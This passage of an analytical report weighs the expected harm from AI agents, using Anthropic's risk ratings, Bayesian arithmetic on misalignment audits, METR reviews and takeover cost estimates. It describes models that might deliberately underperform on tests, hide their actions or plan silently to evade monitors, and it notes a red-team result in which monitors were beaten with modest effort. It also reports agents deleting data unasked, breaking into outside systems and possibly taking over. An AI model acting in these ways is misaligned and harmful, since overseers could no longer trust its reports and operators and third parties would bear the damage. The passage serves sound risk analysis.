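| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% | $10 billion | 20% | $200 million |
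| Unknown, pervasive | 0.1% | $1 trillion | 50% | $500 million |

The total is $710 million. Much of the argument for a low total depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade oversight. If that claim is false, the chance of pervasive misalignment and the share of harm that nobody prevents could both be higher. If they were 1% and 90% respectively, the last row would rise to $9 billion and the total would be about 13 times as large.

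### When finding nothing is reassuring

Anthropic has looked for severe misalignment and has not found it. This is reassuring only to the extent that the search would have found such misalignment if it existed.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned, and that a safe model never raises a false alarm. If Anthropic's checks would catch 95% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.3%:

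0.05 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.003.

If the model can hide and the checks would catch it only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4.5%. A clean result looks the same whether or not the model can hide, so nearly all of the reassurance comes from believing that it can't.

Anthropic supports that belief with tests in which its models do badly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising what they are doing. A model with strong covert capabilities might do badly on purpose, which weakens this evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that its models may be better at this, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. In April, Anthropic did not think Mythos Preview could deceive well enough to invalidate its evidence, even though earlier versions had hidden their actions in rare cases.

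METR has tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that a researcher standing in for a model defeated the monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. This supports Anthropic's case if a model has to plan in writing, but would support it much less if the model could plan silently.

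Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, because it discovered its models' break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its tests. He leans towards an overall risk rating of "medium", and thinks "low" is the lowest Anthropic could justify, since it rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low".

Anthropic's later search is better evidence than its earlier failure to notice, because this time Anthropic was looking. But in the first stage it looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. A model can sabotage an experiment without connecting to anything, so the search does little to rule out such sabotage.

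Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with the rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could find flaws in its reasoning but not incidents it left out. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. Mowshowitz summarises METR's position as questioning the method while agreeing that the risk is low.

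METR had much more access for its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the point at which automating AI research doubles the pace of AI progress. If so, developers may soon rely on AI-run experiments that people have less time to check, which would make sabotage harder to find.

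None of these ratings includes a number. "Low" could mean a yearly chance of one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and that difference was enough to move the catastrophe from the most expensive harm in the first table to the least expensive.

### The case for mostly operator harm

Agents do most of their work on their operators' systems, using their operators' passwords. If 99 of every 100 actions affect the operator's property, and every action is equally likely to go wrong, the operator will suffer 99% of the accidents, even if the agents have no hostile aim or unusual ability.

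The record is consistent with this. In Cyera's largest group of severe cases, coding agents deleted things nobody had told them to delete, usually because they could run destructive commands without asking. Many firms have given agents such access. Most of the known break-ins came from hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic's wider search suggests that break-ins are very rare in other work. Harm to everyone would require a long series of successes that no AI system is known to have completed.

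This is convincing as a claim about frequency, and firms' silence about their own losses makes it stronger. It is less useful for predicting whether a harm will happen at all, because after the incidents of 2026, another deletion and another break-in at an outside organisation both seem close to certain within a year.

### The case against it

The argument fails if "mostly" refers to cost. Suppose agents cost their operators $5 billion a year, and a takeover would cost the $8,500 trillion assumed earlier for the world's wealth and lives. The expected yearly cost of a takeover is then more than $5 billion if its yearly chance is above about one in 1.7 million. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% by 2070, spread evenly over the years, is more than 1,000 times that threshold.

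The estimate of expected harm from a takeover multiplies a guessed probability by the value of nearly everything, so it is reasonable to distrust a comparison that relies on it. But rejecting the guess leaves the expected harm unknown rather than small. Concluding that operators bear most of the expected harm would require positive reasons to put the chance of a takeover below one in 1.7 million, and a few years without a takeover are not enough evidence for that.

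The frequencies could also change, because agents are getting more work outside their operators' systems, where an accident is more likely to harm a third party. The agent that got into Australia's Medicare statistics service was doing ordinary research and had not been given a hacking task.

Developers will probably also correct flaws that hurt operators first, as explained earlier. Cyera thinks that requiring approval before an agent does anything irreversible would prevent most deletions, and it expects the crude failures to be temporary. Suppose agents cause 900 incidents a year that harm operators and 100 that harm outsiders. If operators halve the incidents that harm them every year and the number that harm outsiders stays the same, incidents that harm operators will fall to about 113 a year after three years and 56 after four, below the 100 that harm outsiders. The shift would be slower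 if the same precautions also protected outsiders, as might happen if agents needed approval before using a password they had found.
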